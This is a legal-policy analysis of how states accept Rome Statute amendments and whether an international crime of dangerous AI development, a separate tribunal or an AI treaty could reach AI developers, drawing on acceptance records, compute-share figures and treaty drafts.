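New Zealand and Norway provide the clearest evidence that the aggression amendment deters some governments that are willing to accept other amendments. Both have accepted the amendments on poison, biological weapons, undetectable fragments and starvation, and New Zealand was the first country for which the starvation amendment took effect. Neither has accepted the aggression amendment, although Norway is preparing to. Mexico, Romania and Mauritius have also accepted the poison amendment but not the aggression amendment, which was adopted a day later.

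The records of the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Japan are harder to interpret. All four have resisted wider jurisdiction over aggression, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because they have not accepted the weapons amendments either.

### What campaigns have achieved

Liechtenstein became the first state to accept the aggression amendments on 8 May 2012. A timeline kept by the Assembly of States Parties lists a workshop on ratification at New York University seven weeks later. Four years after the workshop, thirty states had accepted the amendments. Parliamentarians for Global Action says it contributed to ratification of the Kampala amendments in seven countries. The claim is plausible, but nobody can tell how many of the seven would have ratified anyway.

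Having an advocate in parliament seems to help ratification. Bernard Georges, a member of the Seychelles parliament, sits on the executive committee of Parliamentarians for Global Action, and the group's *Rome Statute Campaign Update* (2025) presents his country's ratification as one of the year's successes. Seychelles accepted the later amendments on the same day as the one on aggression.

Now that the target of thirty acceptances has been met, campaigners need another reason for governments to hurry. crimeofaggression.info's *Why ICC States Parties Should Ratify the Crime of Aggression Amendments*, from August 2026, argues that more acceptances before the special session planned for 2029 would make it harder for sceptics to say that the crime lacks support. It also argues that each acceptance adds some protection against attack, though how much depends on the unresolved dispute over members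 that have not accepted.

Global Rights Compliance's *Mobilising Ratification of the Rome Statute Starvation Amendment* offers governments a ratification guidebook and help with adapting their laws. This is the right kind of help, because a ready-made draft saves a small justice ministry months of work. It is unclear from the acceptances so far whether it has persuaded any government, because most of the accepting states were dealing with the weapons amendments at the same time.

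### No known prosecutions

According to the August 2026 paper, no court has yet interpreted the definition of aggression. No one appears to have been publicly charged under the weapons or starvation amendments. The Court's 2024 warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu includes starvation as a method of warfare, but that charge is based on the original 1998 crime, which covers wars between states.

Prosecutions under the amendments are unlikely, given which states have accepted them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria, Mali and Colombia have all had internal armed conflicts this century, and none has accepted the amendments on poison or starvation in civil wars. Ukraine has accepted both, along with the 2017 weapons amendments, but it is fighting Russia, which is not a member, and the exemptions for non-members may protect Russians from charges under the amendments.

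### Predicting acceptances of a new crime

The figures at six years, between 17 and 30 acceptances, are a weak guide to how many states would accept a new crime. Governments accepted many of the six amendments in batches, so the record amounts to perhaps three separate cases, and it mixes trivial amendments with a contested one. An amendment on ecocide or dangerous AI development would also add a wholly new crime and make company executives liable for peacetime business, and none of the six did either.

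The sample also includes only amendments that members adopted by consensus. If a new crime passed with only 84 votes, up to 41 members would not have supported it, and states would probably accept it more slowly.

States could also accept a new crime faster if they cared about it. The Rome Statute received the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect in less than four years, although it required far more of each state than a ban on blinding lasers does. States also accepted the aggression amendments fastest while the campaign had a target number of ratifications to reach. Sponsors of a new crime could create a similar target by delaying the Court's jurisdiction until a set number of members had accepted the amendment, but they might never reach that number.

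The record is more useful for predicting which states would accept a new amendment first. The 54 members that have accepted at least one amendment on crimes, most of them European or Latin American, have shown that they can complete the process. The other 71 have accepted none in up to sixteen years. For some of them the reason may only be inertia, and a government that never accepted the amendment on blinding lasers might still act quickly on a crime it had helped to write.

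## Whom a crime of dangerous AI development would reach

No state is known to have proposed a crime of dangerous AI development to the Assembly of States Parties. At the end of 2024 the Working Group on Amendments had proposals from seven sponsors before it, and none of those listed in the Assembly's report for that year concerns AI. The closest ideas come from academic writers.

### What writers have proposed

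*Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Pearce, 2025) starts from proposals for a treaty that would stop developers from building AI systems above a certain scale, for example by capping the computing power they may use. Most writers on such treaties borrow from arms control, where inspectors check what governments do. Pearce, a law researcher at the Australian National University, thinks the comparison is weak because private companies do most of the work on AI. Pearce suggests that treaty drafters study the International Criminal Court, the leading example of an international body that enforces rules against people instead of states.

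Pearce especially recommends the Rome Statute's rule that the Court acts only when national authorities do not, and its detailed duties to cooperate, which would matter because a developer's staff, offices and data centres may be in different countries. But Pearce does not propose amending the Statute. The Court cannot try companies, many people would see reckless AI development as less heinous than genocide, and Pearce calls it "improbable" that trying such cases in an international criminal court is politically feasible. Pearce would prefer a treaty with its own penalties, like those in the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of €35 million for prohibited AI practices.

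*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues for a crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, under a specialised convention. It treats omnicide as distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and considers the matter urgent because new technologies could let even small groups cause extinction. The intent requirement would exclude nearly every AI developer, since a company that builds a dangerous system normally wants it to be useful.

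In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime with a lower threshold, "postericide", which covers reckless as well as intentional conduct that is fit to bring humanity close to extinction. The prosecutor would not need to show that a catastrophe followed or give an exact probability of one. It would be enough that the possible loss is massive, the way it could happen is well understood, the conditions for it are building up, and prevention would not be too burdensome.

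McKinnon lists AI among the dangers, but groups it with those for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change or nuclear war. An AI executive on trial for postericide would therefore argue that nobody understands well enough how an AI system could cause extinction. A crime of breaking a specific international rule avoids this argument, because the prosecutor has to prove only that the accused built a system the rule prohibits. The cases below assume a crime of that kind.

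Existing law does not fill the gap. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, based on the right to life and the principle of taking precautions against uncertain but grave harm. But this duty falls on governments and does not make engineers criminally liable. The Court's Prosecutor has also drafted a policy on cyber-enabled crimes, and the *Position Paper* of the ICCBA, a bar association for lawyers at the Court, welcomes its coverage of conduct that AI facilitates. But the policy concerns people who use AI to commit one of the four existing crimes.

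### Where companies build the most advanced AI

Most of the leading developers are in countries that have not joined the Court:

| Developer | Main base | Member of the Court? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX | United States | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | China | No |
| Google DeepMind | London, with many staff in California | The United Kingdom is, the United States is not |
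| Mistral | France | Yes |

The computing capacity needed to train large AI systems is concentrated in the same two non-member countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives the American share as 78 per cent for the first half of 2026.

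Figures since 2022 put the share of all other countries together at about 18 per cent. The Court's members must have less than that, because the 18 per cent also includes India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other non-members. A reasonable guess for the members' share is about 10 per cent.

The Court's member states host few of the largest AI data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea, all members of the Court, had no major AI data centres known to be operating.

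This could change somewhat. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned sites includes a French campus with about 500,000 advanced chips and a South Korean one that would draw up to three gigawatts, both expected in 2028. But it also includes a five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, assumes that Europe will have only around 5 per cent of world capacity in 2031.

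The share of chips is only a rough guide to the Court's reach, because the Court tries people, and only their nationality and where they work matter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the location of a computing cluster does not determine who owns it or who can use it, since many customers rent capacity over the internet. A team in Paris can train a system on chips in Texas. Ownership and location can also diverge widely. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production on Swiss territory to only one.

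### Seven cases

Suppose the members add an AI development crime under the crimes rule, and it covers training a prohibited system. The cases below apply the nine combinations of nationality and place to people who might be accused of it, assuming the Security Council has not referred the situation. The last column applies only if the members repeat the Kampala understanding in the new resolution, which would give non-members the same protection as members that have not accepted the crime. "After acceptance" means after the amendment has taken effect for that country.

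| Accused and place of work | Literal text | With the Kampala understanding |
|---|---|---|
| American staff of a US laboratory, in Texas | No trial | No trial |
| American researcher in London, before British acceptance | No trial | No trial |
| American researcher in London, after British acceptance | Trial possible | No trial |
| British researcher in London, after British acceptance | Trial possible | Trial possible |
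| French national in California, after French acceptance | Trial possible | No trial |
| German engineer whose firm moves from Germany, which has accepted, to Ireland, which has not | No trial for work in Ireland | No trial for work in Ireland |
| German engineer whose firm moves from Germany to the United Arab Emirates | Trial possible | No trial |

The Court cannot try the staff in Texas because they are not nationals of a member state and did not act in one. The Prosecutor might try to establish a link to a member state by arguing that the system endangers people everywhere. In the Myanmar case, the judges accepted jurisdiction over deportation because the victims crossed into a member state, which completed the crime there. The crime of training a prohibited system, however, would be complete in Texas. If the drafters made harm part of the crime, some of the crime could take place in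 a member state, but the Court could not prosecute anyone until the harm occurred.

If the United Kingdom accepted the amendment, the Kampala understanding would allow the Court to try a British researcher working in London but not an American colleague on the same project, even if the American led it. Under the literal text of Article 121(5), the Court could try both. A researcher with both nationalities would be a difficult case under the understanding, because Article 121(5) has no rule for a national of two states when only one has accepted.

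On the literal text, the Court has jurisdiction over the French researcher in California, but the United States would be very unlikely to hand anyone over. The researcher would risk arrest on a visit home, because France would have to cooperate with the Court. The understanding would remove that risk, because the work took place in a country that has not accepted the crime.

A company's move to Ireland would protect its German staff for work they did there, but not for anything they had done in Germany. On the literal text, Ireland would be safer for them than Abu Dhabi, where the jurisdiction bar would not apply and the Court could still have jurisdiction based on their German nationality. Protection would be less certain for managers who directed the training from Germany, because the Statute does not specify whether the bar applies to a crime committed only partly in Ireland.

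The company could also sell the finished system in Germany, where building it would have been illegal. Pearce calls this kind of escape the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". The drafters could narrow the loophole by making it a crime to operate or sell a prohibited system as well as to train one. The German managers who put the system on sale would then commit a crime in Germany, whatever the law in Ireland.

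If Americans in California train a prohibited system on rented chips in France after France has accepted the amendment, a prosecutor could plausibly argue from the literal text that they committed part of the crime in France, because the calculations take place there. If the understanding applied, this argument would fail because the accused are American.

### Why a state would hesitate to accept first

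If France accepts the crime before any other state, the Court can try only French nationals under the Kampala understanding, and only for work they do in France. Under the literal text, it can also try French nationals who work in non-member states, and American or Chinese nationals who work in France. Under either reading, French acceptance does not affect what American companies do in the United States.

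France would therefore bear nearly all of the rule's burden but gain little safety. A system that escaped human control in Texas would be as dangerous to France as to a country that had never accepted the amendment. In an invented example, if French laboratories did 2 per cent of the world's most dangerous AI work, and half of it stopped and half moved abroad when France accepted the amendment, the world total would fall by only 1 per cent. The result would be similar for any member with a small share of the industry.

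Governments might also fear losing investment even in lawful projects. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its total value. If lawyers needed months to decide whether a planned training run was criminal, a company would have good reason to choose a country where the question did not arise.

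Countries with no advanced AI industry would lose almost nothing by accepting the amendment. If they accepted, companies could not use them as refuges, at least for staff from other accepting states, but few existing projects would come under the crime. Members with more at stake, including the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea, have not accepted any of the earlier amendments on crimes.

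American retaliation would be another worry. Akane (2026), in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, reported in November that nine of the Court's eighteen judges were under American sanctions, and that a Moscow court had sentenced nine of the Court's elected officials in December 2025. A British government that arrested an American AI researcher for the Court could expect a severe response. Members would probably include the Kampala understanding to avoid such a dispute. Accepting the amendment would then be diplomatically safer but less attractive to industry, because British researchers would face prosecution for work that their American colleagues in the same office could do without that risk.

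A government that has already decided to restrain its own laboratories may still want to accept the amendment before others do in order to bind its successors, since acceptance is hard to undo without leaving the Court. Other countries would then have more reason to believe that the restraint would last, which could help in negotiations. The promise would matter most coming from the United States or China, but neither can accept the amendment without joining the Court.

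### What a partial crime could achieve

The best argument for a crime that only some states accept is that it could lead them to change their national laws. A state that wants to keep cases from the International Criminal Court needs a matching offence in its own law, and the jurisdiction bar would not apply to its own courts. If Britain accepted the amendment and passed such a law, an English court could try the American researcher in London even if the Kampala understanding stopped the Court from doing so. Parliament could also extend the offence to companies, which the Court cannot try.

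But a state that accepts an amendment may not change its domestic law, and most states that accepted the aggression amendments have not added the new definition to theirs. A government can also legislate without waiting for an amendment, as the European Union did with its AI Act. The amendment would help mainly by giving parliaments a common text and a reason to act, and it would help more in countries that had no plans to legislate.

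Supporters could also hope that stigma would deter people. An engineer who would accept the risk of their company being fined might refuse to take part in something that 40 countries call an international crime. The ecocide campaign provides some evidence that a proposal can spread an idea before it becomes law. Its leader told The Brussels Times that the term was "virtually unknown and undiscussed" a few years before Vanuatu's amendment, though this doesn't show that any company has polluted less.

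Stigma also depends on wide agreement that the conduct is wrong. If the US and Chinese governments described the crime as an attack on their industries, many researchers in those countries would probably accept that view. The stigma could weaken further if the court held no trials for the crime, as it has held none for aggression so far.

Pressure on staff is more promising, because AI laboratories recruit around the world. Under the literal text, researchers from accepting countries would risk prosecution for working on a prohibited system in California. Some would leave the project, and others might ask their employer for proof that it was legal. The pressure would be much weaker if the drafters limited the crime to people in control of a company, as the Statute limits aggression to leaders of a state. It would largely disappear under the Kampala understanding, because work in the United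 States would then be outside the Court's jurisdiction whatever the researcher's nationality.

The Court's members have more influence over suppliers than their small share of computing capacity suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies supply most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Chip production itself is harder to reach because Taiwan is outside the Court, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

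*Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* explains that a person can be criminally responsible for instigating or assisting a crime, or for failing to prevent a subordinate from committing it. Once the Netherlands had accepted the amendment, a Dutch executive who sent equipment to a laboratory that was breaking the rule might therefore face charges.

The Prosecutor would find this hard to prove. Article 25(3)(c) covers someone who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an executive could say the purpose was to make a sale. Another paragraph covers knowing contributions to a group's crime, but the Prosecutor would have to show that the executive knew what the laboratory intended to build, and most equipment leaves the factory long before anyone chooses a particular training run. The defence could also invoke the Kampala understanding, arguing that the crime took place in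 the United States and that Americans committed it.

Export controls would put more direct pressure on suppliers than the threat of prosecution, because the Dutch government can refuse an export licence for a machine without proving what anyone intended. The threat of prosecution would be most useful against someone who evaded those controls by secretly shipping equipment to a project they knew to be illegal.

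### Keeping a technical definition up to date

If breaking a specific AI rule is to be a crime, the rule needs a clear test of which systems it prohibits. Drafters of AI treaties often use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a system, known as FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits training in this way, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts its best-guess numbers in the treaty text. A numerical limit makes it easier for developers to know what is illegal, but it soon goes out of date.

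A threshold based on training computation can become too high because developers learn to do more with less computing. Stanford HAI describes a model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed for training is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model with 90 times fewer parameters would need about 90 times fewer operations for the same amount of text. A system could then fall well below the threshold and still be as capable as those the drafters meant to prohibit.

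Growth in computing power also makes any fixed limit easier to cross. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, this computing power would triple in the 15 months that even the fastest possible amendment would take. If an update took six years to gather acceptances, it would grow more than 200-fold.

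If the threshold is in the Statute, each change to it requires an amendment, and under the crimes rule different thresholds could bind different states. Suppose the original crime covers any training run above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and an update lowers the threshold to 10^25. Of three member states, A accepts both the original crime and the update, B accepts only the original crime, and C accepts neither.

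| Accused and place of work | Run of 5 × 10^25 operations | Run of 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| A's national in A | Trial possible | Trial possible |
| A's national in B | No trial | Trial possible |
| B's national in A | No trial | Trial possible |
| B's national in B | No trial | Trial possible |
| C's national in A | No trial | No trial |

The Court can apply the lower limit only if both the accused's state and the state where the work took place have accepted it. If state A has accepted it and state B has not, an engineer from each could run the same training job together in A, and only the engineer from A would be committing an international crime. After several updates to the limit, a company would have to check which one applied to each employee in each country.

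The table assumes that B's refusal of the update blocks only the lower limit and leaves the original crime in place. The drafters should make this clear in the text.

Raising the limit would cause a different problem. Under Article 24, if the law changes before final judgment, the version more favourable to the accused applies. If members decided that 10^26 operations had become safe and raised the limit to 10^27, someone on trial for a run below the new limit might have to go free, even if the run had been dangerous at the time.

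It is also uncertain which amendment rule would govern an update. If the crime were defined in a separate new article, changing a number there would not amend Article 5 or any other article named in the crimes rule. If the general rule applied, changing one figure would require 110 acceptances, even if the crime were in force for 40 states. The drafters could avoid this by placing the definition in Article 5 itself.

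The Elements of Crimes, which help judges interpret the definitions, would be much easier to update because changes need no ratification. The Assembly could use them to settle how to count operations when a developer splits one run among several data centres, or whether to include later training of an existing model. The Elements could also explain what an engineer on a large team must have known about the size of the run.

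But the Elements must be consistent with the Statute. If the Statute sets the limit at 10^26 operations, the Assembly cannot use the Elements to lower it to 10^25, or to prohibit a dangerous system built with little computing. Article 22 also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

The drafters could leave the number out of the Statute and put it in the Elements instead. States that accepted the crime would then be agreeing in advance to later changes made by a two-thirds vote. Some would object that this takes away their right to consent to each change, and they could point to how the Statute treats weapons. Article 8 prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering only if an annex lists them, and the 1998 conference required a full amendment, rather than a simpler procedure, to add anything to that annex.

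A broader definition would leave more to the Elements. The Statute could prohibit training a system that the developer knows is substantially likely to escape human control, much as the ecocide proposal refers to severe damage without giving a figure. The Elements could then set a threshold number of operations above which judges should normally find such a risk, and the Assembly could revise it every year. Judges could disregard the threshold, and a developer below it could still face trial. Developers would be less certain about what was legal, and the Prosecutor would have to prove in each case that the accused knew of the danger.

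## Ways to widen the reach of a new crime

Sponsors who wanted an AI development crime to reach more people could place it outside Articles 5 to 8 or rely on Security Council referrals. They could also change the opt-in rule for new crimes, attach conditions to the amendment, or write a separate treaty instead of amending the Rome Statute.

### Changing Article 121(5) first

The members could remove the jurisdiction bar before they add the crime. That change would come under the general rule, so it would bind every member after 110 of them accepted it. The members could then add the new crime through a second amendment under the revised rule.

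If the members deleted only the sentence containing the bar, a new crime would still enter into force one state at a time, but the Court would need only one link to an accepting member, as it does for the original crimes. It could try the German engineer whose firm moved to Ireland, because Germany had accepted the crime. On the literal text, this is the only one of the seven AI cases above whose result would change. The Kampala understanding would probably no longer apply either, because it only extends the bar to non-members.

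The sponsors would do better to replace paragraph 5 with a lower threshold than to delete it. A new crime could, for example, bind all members once two-thirds of them had accepted it. If the paragraph were simply deleted, every new crime would come under the general rule, and the sponsors would need 110 acceptances to change the procedure and another 110 to add the crime.

Taking the two steps together could save time. The Assembly could adopt both texts on the same day, and governments could take both through parliament together, as many did with the two amendments of 2010. The new crime would first take effect under the present rule for the states that accepted it, and the bar would end a year after the 110th state accepted the amendment removing it.

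However, the drafters would have to protect the choices states have already made. Germany has accepted the amendment on blinding lasers, but Japan has not. If the bar were removed without such protection, the Court could try a Japanese soldier for using such a laser in Germany, although Japan had never agreed to the crime. France and the United Kingdom would also lose the text they relied on in 2017 to shield their leaders from prosecution for the crime of aggression.

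The members have never amended Article 121. To amend the crimes rule, they would have to give up, in advance, their protection against crimes that nobody has yet thought of. They have been slow to accept even the deletion of Article 124, though they lose nothing by it. A sponsor could ask for less by proposing to lift the bar for one named crime, but that would still take 110 acceptances. None of these changes would give the Court jurisdiction over Americans working in Texas.

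### Conditions on when the crime starts

Sponsors could also keep the opt-in rule and promise each government that it would not be bound alone. The aggression amendments did this by requiring 30 acceptances before the Court could exercise its jurisdiction. Such a clause limits only what the Court may do, so it does not conflict with the rule on entry into force.

A minimum number of acceptances would not by itself reassure France, since the first 30 states to accept an AI crime might have no advanced AI industry. The drafters could also require those states to hold a minimum share of computing capacity, much as climate treaties have done with emissions. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55 per cent of the world's emissions, and it took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. The Kyoto Protocol, which had a similar test, took more than seven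 years and depended on Russia's ratification because the United States had refused to ratify. For an AI crime, the drafters would have to measure the share among the Court's members only, because the members have roughly 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and could not reach 55 per cent of the total.

Requiring specific states to join is riskier, because any one of them can then block entry into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Thirty years later it is still not in force, and the United States and China are among those that signed but never ratified.

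The drafters could also delay the Court's jurisdiction over the new crime until the United States and China had both banned the same conduct in their own law. This would answer the complaint that France bears the burden while American laboratories carry on, but it would also let either the United States or China prevent the Court from ever prosecuting the crime.

European governments chose a looser formula for the court they are setting up to try Russian leaders for aggression. The Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* (2026), the 15 May decision that created the court's management committee, sets no exact number of states. The states that have finished their national procedures decide together when there are enough of them. There must be more than 16, they must find the budget acceptable, and all the major contributors must agree, so a slow government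 can hold up the rest only if it is a major contributor.

Conditions on when the new crime takes effect would not give the Court power over anyone the opt-in rule already protects, so they would help only if they persuaded more states to accept the amendment. Companies could also see how long they had before the crime applied. If the clause followed the aggression model and excluded conduct before the start date, a laboratory could hurry to finish a prohibited system while only 25 states had accepted.

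### A separate court: the Special Tribunal for Ukraine

States that cannot get what they want from the Rome Statute can create another court. Ukraine and its allies are creating one for aggression, which JusticeInfo's *Tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) calls the first international tribunal for that crime since Nuremberg and Tokyo. Ukraine is a member of the ICC but could not use it for this crime, because Article 15 bis(5) excludes aggression by nationals of non-members such as Russia, and Russia could veto a Security Council referral.

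The Council of Europe's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) traces the idea for the tribunal to an article by the law professor Philippe Sands soon after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Legal experts from about 40 states worked out the details. On 25 June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, signed the founding agreement, which includes the tribunal's statute as an attachment. In May 2026, 36 states and the European Union adopted an agreement on the management committee, which will run and pay for the tribunal and elect its judges.

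The tribunal has not yet opened. On 28 November 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law allowing Ukraine to join the tribunal's management committee, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026). Ukraine was the tenth state to complete its parliamentary steps, and the agreement needs at least 17. h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026) lists the others as the United Kingdom, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. The Netherlands offered on 3 July to host the tribunal for as long as it exists, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Delval (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for Ukraine*, expected work to begin in 2027.

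The tribunal will be able to investigate senior political and military leaders, issue arrest warrants and hold trials. The suspects need not be Russian, and the Council of Europe's answers mention Belarusians and North Koreans who played a significant part in the aggression. Judges may try suspects in their absence, but anyone convicted this way can ask for a new trial if they later appear in person. *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression Against Ukraine*, a paper in the law journal *European Papers*, predicts that most trials will take place without the accused. An amnesty in a peace agreement would not prevent a prosecution.

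Vladimir Putin is nevertheless safe from trial there while he is president. Under Article 23(5) of the tribunal's statute, a judge cannot confirm an indictment against a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister until they leave office or the state waives their immunity. The Prosecutor can still collect evidence, prepare the indictment and publish the allegations. The tribunal will also depend on cooperation agreements with individual states, and if the ICC is holding a suspect, the ICC's case comes first. Delval reports that, in response, Russia's parliament passed a law in May 2026 authorising Putin to send troops abroad to protect Russians facing trial in courts that Moscow does not recognise.

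The tribunal's powers come from Ukraine's right to punish a crime committed on its territory. In *A Significant Precedent*, Schophaus (2026) takes this as support for the view that states creating an international court delegate jurisdiction they already have. The rival view is that such a court exercises a right to punish that belongs to the international community as a whole.

If delegation is the correct basis, a group of states could give an AI court their combined power over AI work done on their territory or by their nationals. Britain could make it a crime to train a prohibited system and let the court try an American researcher for doing so in London. Neither the jurisdiction bar nor the Kampala understanding would apply, because both concern only the ICC. But Britain could not delegate power over what an American does in Texas, because it would normally have none.

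A new court would have some advantages over an amendment. Its founders could let it try companies, which the ICC cannot do. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, an earlier court of this kind, convicted a newspaper company of contempt in 2016. The founders could also allow trials in the defendant's absence, which the Rome Statute generally rules out. The head of an AI laboratory would not have the immunity that protects Putin as a serving head of state.

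The Ukrainian model is hard to copy, though. The Max Planck Society's *Aggressor on trial* points out that it works because the war is in Europe and the victim state belongs to the Council of Europe. Neither Ukraine nor the Council could put anyone on trial for a war far outside the continent. Aggression was also a crime under Ukrainian and international law long before anyone proposed the tribunal, whereas the founders of an AI court would have to create the crime as well as the court.

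France and the United Kingdom adopted the May 2026 agreement, although in 2017 they had insisted that the ICC not prosecute leaders of member states that hadn't accepted the aggression amendment. Governments seem more willing to support a court aimed at another country's leaders than one that might try their own citizens. An AI court with jurisdiction over London and Paris would start with British and French staff at AI developers.

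Setting up the Special Tribunal has been slow, even with a war to drive it. It has taken almost five years since Sands's article, and the court still has no judges. ZMINA's *Council of Europe sets up steering committee for Special Tribunal* quotes diplomats who called the pace a record for international criminal justice, because only a year passed between the political decision in Lviv and the vote of May 2026.

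### A treaty that leaves trials to national courts

Governments can agree to punish conduct without creating a court. Under the 1984 Convention against Torture, each party must make torture a crime. If it finds a suspect on its territory, it must send the case to its own prosecutors or extradite the person, even if the torture happened elsewhere and involved none of its citizens. The United States and China are parties, although neither has joined the ICC.

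The best-known case shows how slowly this can work. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. Belgium sought his extradition, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had to put the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

Under a similar duty in an AI treaty, the German engineer who went to Abu Dhabi to train a prohibited system would risk arrest in every country that had joined. An American engineer who trained such a system would risk arrest while on holiday in Spain. But if the United States had not joined, it would probably object to that arrest as strongly as it objects to the ICC.

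The published drafts of AI treaties borrow from arms control instead of using this method, so their main duties fall on governments. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has parties ban the development, possession and use of any system above 10^24 operations, by both companies and armies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the same limit on training, under a coalition led by the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also uses that figure and sets out the duties in more detail.

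| Text | Individuals | Enforcement | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Parties report suspected developers to the Security Council and protect whistleblowers | Each party enforces the ban; an agency follows after further talks | No penalties or trade limits |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Legal bans on dangerous research; interviews with researchers | Inspectors monitor AI chips; the two leading powers also make their own checks | Export controls, sanctions and visa bans, with disruption of projects if needed |
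| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | National agencies penalise banned research | An international agency inspects sites, if necessary at short notice | Chip sales refused by default; sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

The United States or China could weaken Miotti's reporting duty by vetoing any Security Council action on a report about one of its own laboratories. The draft leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, so at first a party would have to rely largely on the other governments' good faith.

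*An International Agreement* gives more weight to the problem of outsiders. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. It therefore relies on tracking chips, because large training runs need thousands of them and few companies can make them.

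The agreement would also set a strict limit on training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as that limit would allow. A criminal law with the same limit would cover work that companies have done openly for years, which would make it harder to establish the stigma of an international crime.

*A Tentative Draft* has the strongest provisions on individuals. Each party must set penalties severe enough to deter banned research, and inspectors may interview researchers and monitor their homes and workplaces. But the draft leaves the penalties to national law and does not require parties to extradite anyone, so a government secretly running its own project would have little reason to punish the scientists it had hired. Inspections address this problem better than trials do because they do not depend on the suspect state's prosecutors.

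The parties to that draft would agree that a justified strike on a data centre is not aggression. Their agreement could not bind non-signatories or the ICC's judges. If a state had accepted the aggression amendments, had not opted out, and bombed a laboratory in another state, the judges would apply Article 8 bis and ask whether the attack manifestly violated the UN Charter.

One proposal, in a footnote to the draft, is to extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". The draft defines ASI (artificial superintelligence) as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The change would amend Article 7 of the Rome Statute, so the crimes rule and the bar would apply. The members would also have to drop the requirement of an attack on civilians. Even then, as with omnicide, few researchers would fit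 the description.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines criminal law with inspections. Its 193 parties, which include the United States and China, accept international inspectors. They must also criminalize the acts it prohibits, both for anyone on their territory and for their nationals anywhere. An AI treaty on these lines would not need the ICC, and it would cover AI development in Texas if the United States joined.

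### Updating the rules unless someone objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows updates to technical rules without fresh ratifications, through what lawyers call tacit acceptance, in which a state consents by staying silent. If the 41-state Executive Council recommends a change to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, called schedules, the change counts as approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the conference of all parties decides. An approved change takes effect for every party 180 days after they receive notice of it.

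The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to its schedules in 2019, after a Novichok nerve agent was used in Salisbury, England, the year before. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents in October 2018, and Russia proposed its own list. The proposals were not approved by default for lack of objection, so they went to the conference of the parties. It adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019, leaving one disputed group of chemicals out of Russia's list. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. No parliament had to ratify them, although some countries had to adjust their own regulations.

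That is much faster than any amendment to the Rome Statute, but the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical, including Novichok, as a weapon. The additions placed the named substances under the strictest controls on production and transfer. Governments may be more cautious about a change that turns lawful work into a crime.

*A Tentative Draft* has a similar rule for changes to its own text. A change that the Executive Council recommends to all parties counts as approved if nobody rejects it within 90 days. Technical limits have a quicker procedure. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the agency can lower the permitted number of operations at once, but the new limit lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it by a majority.

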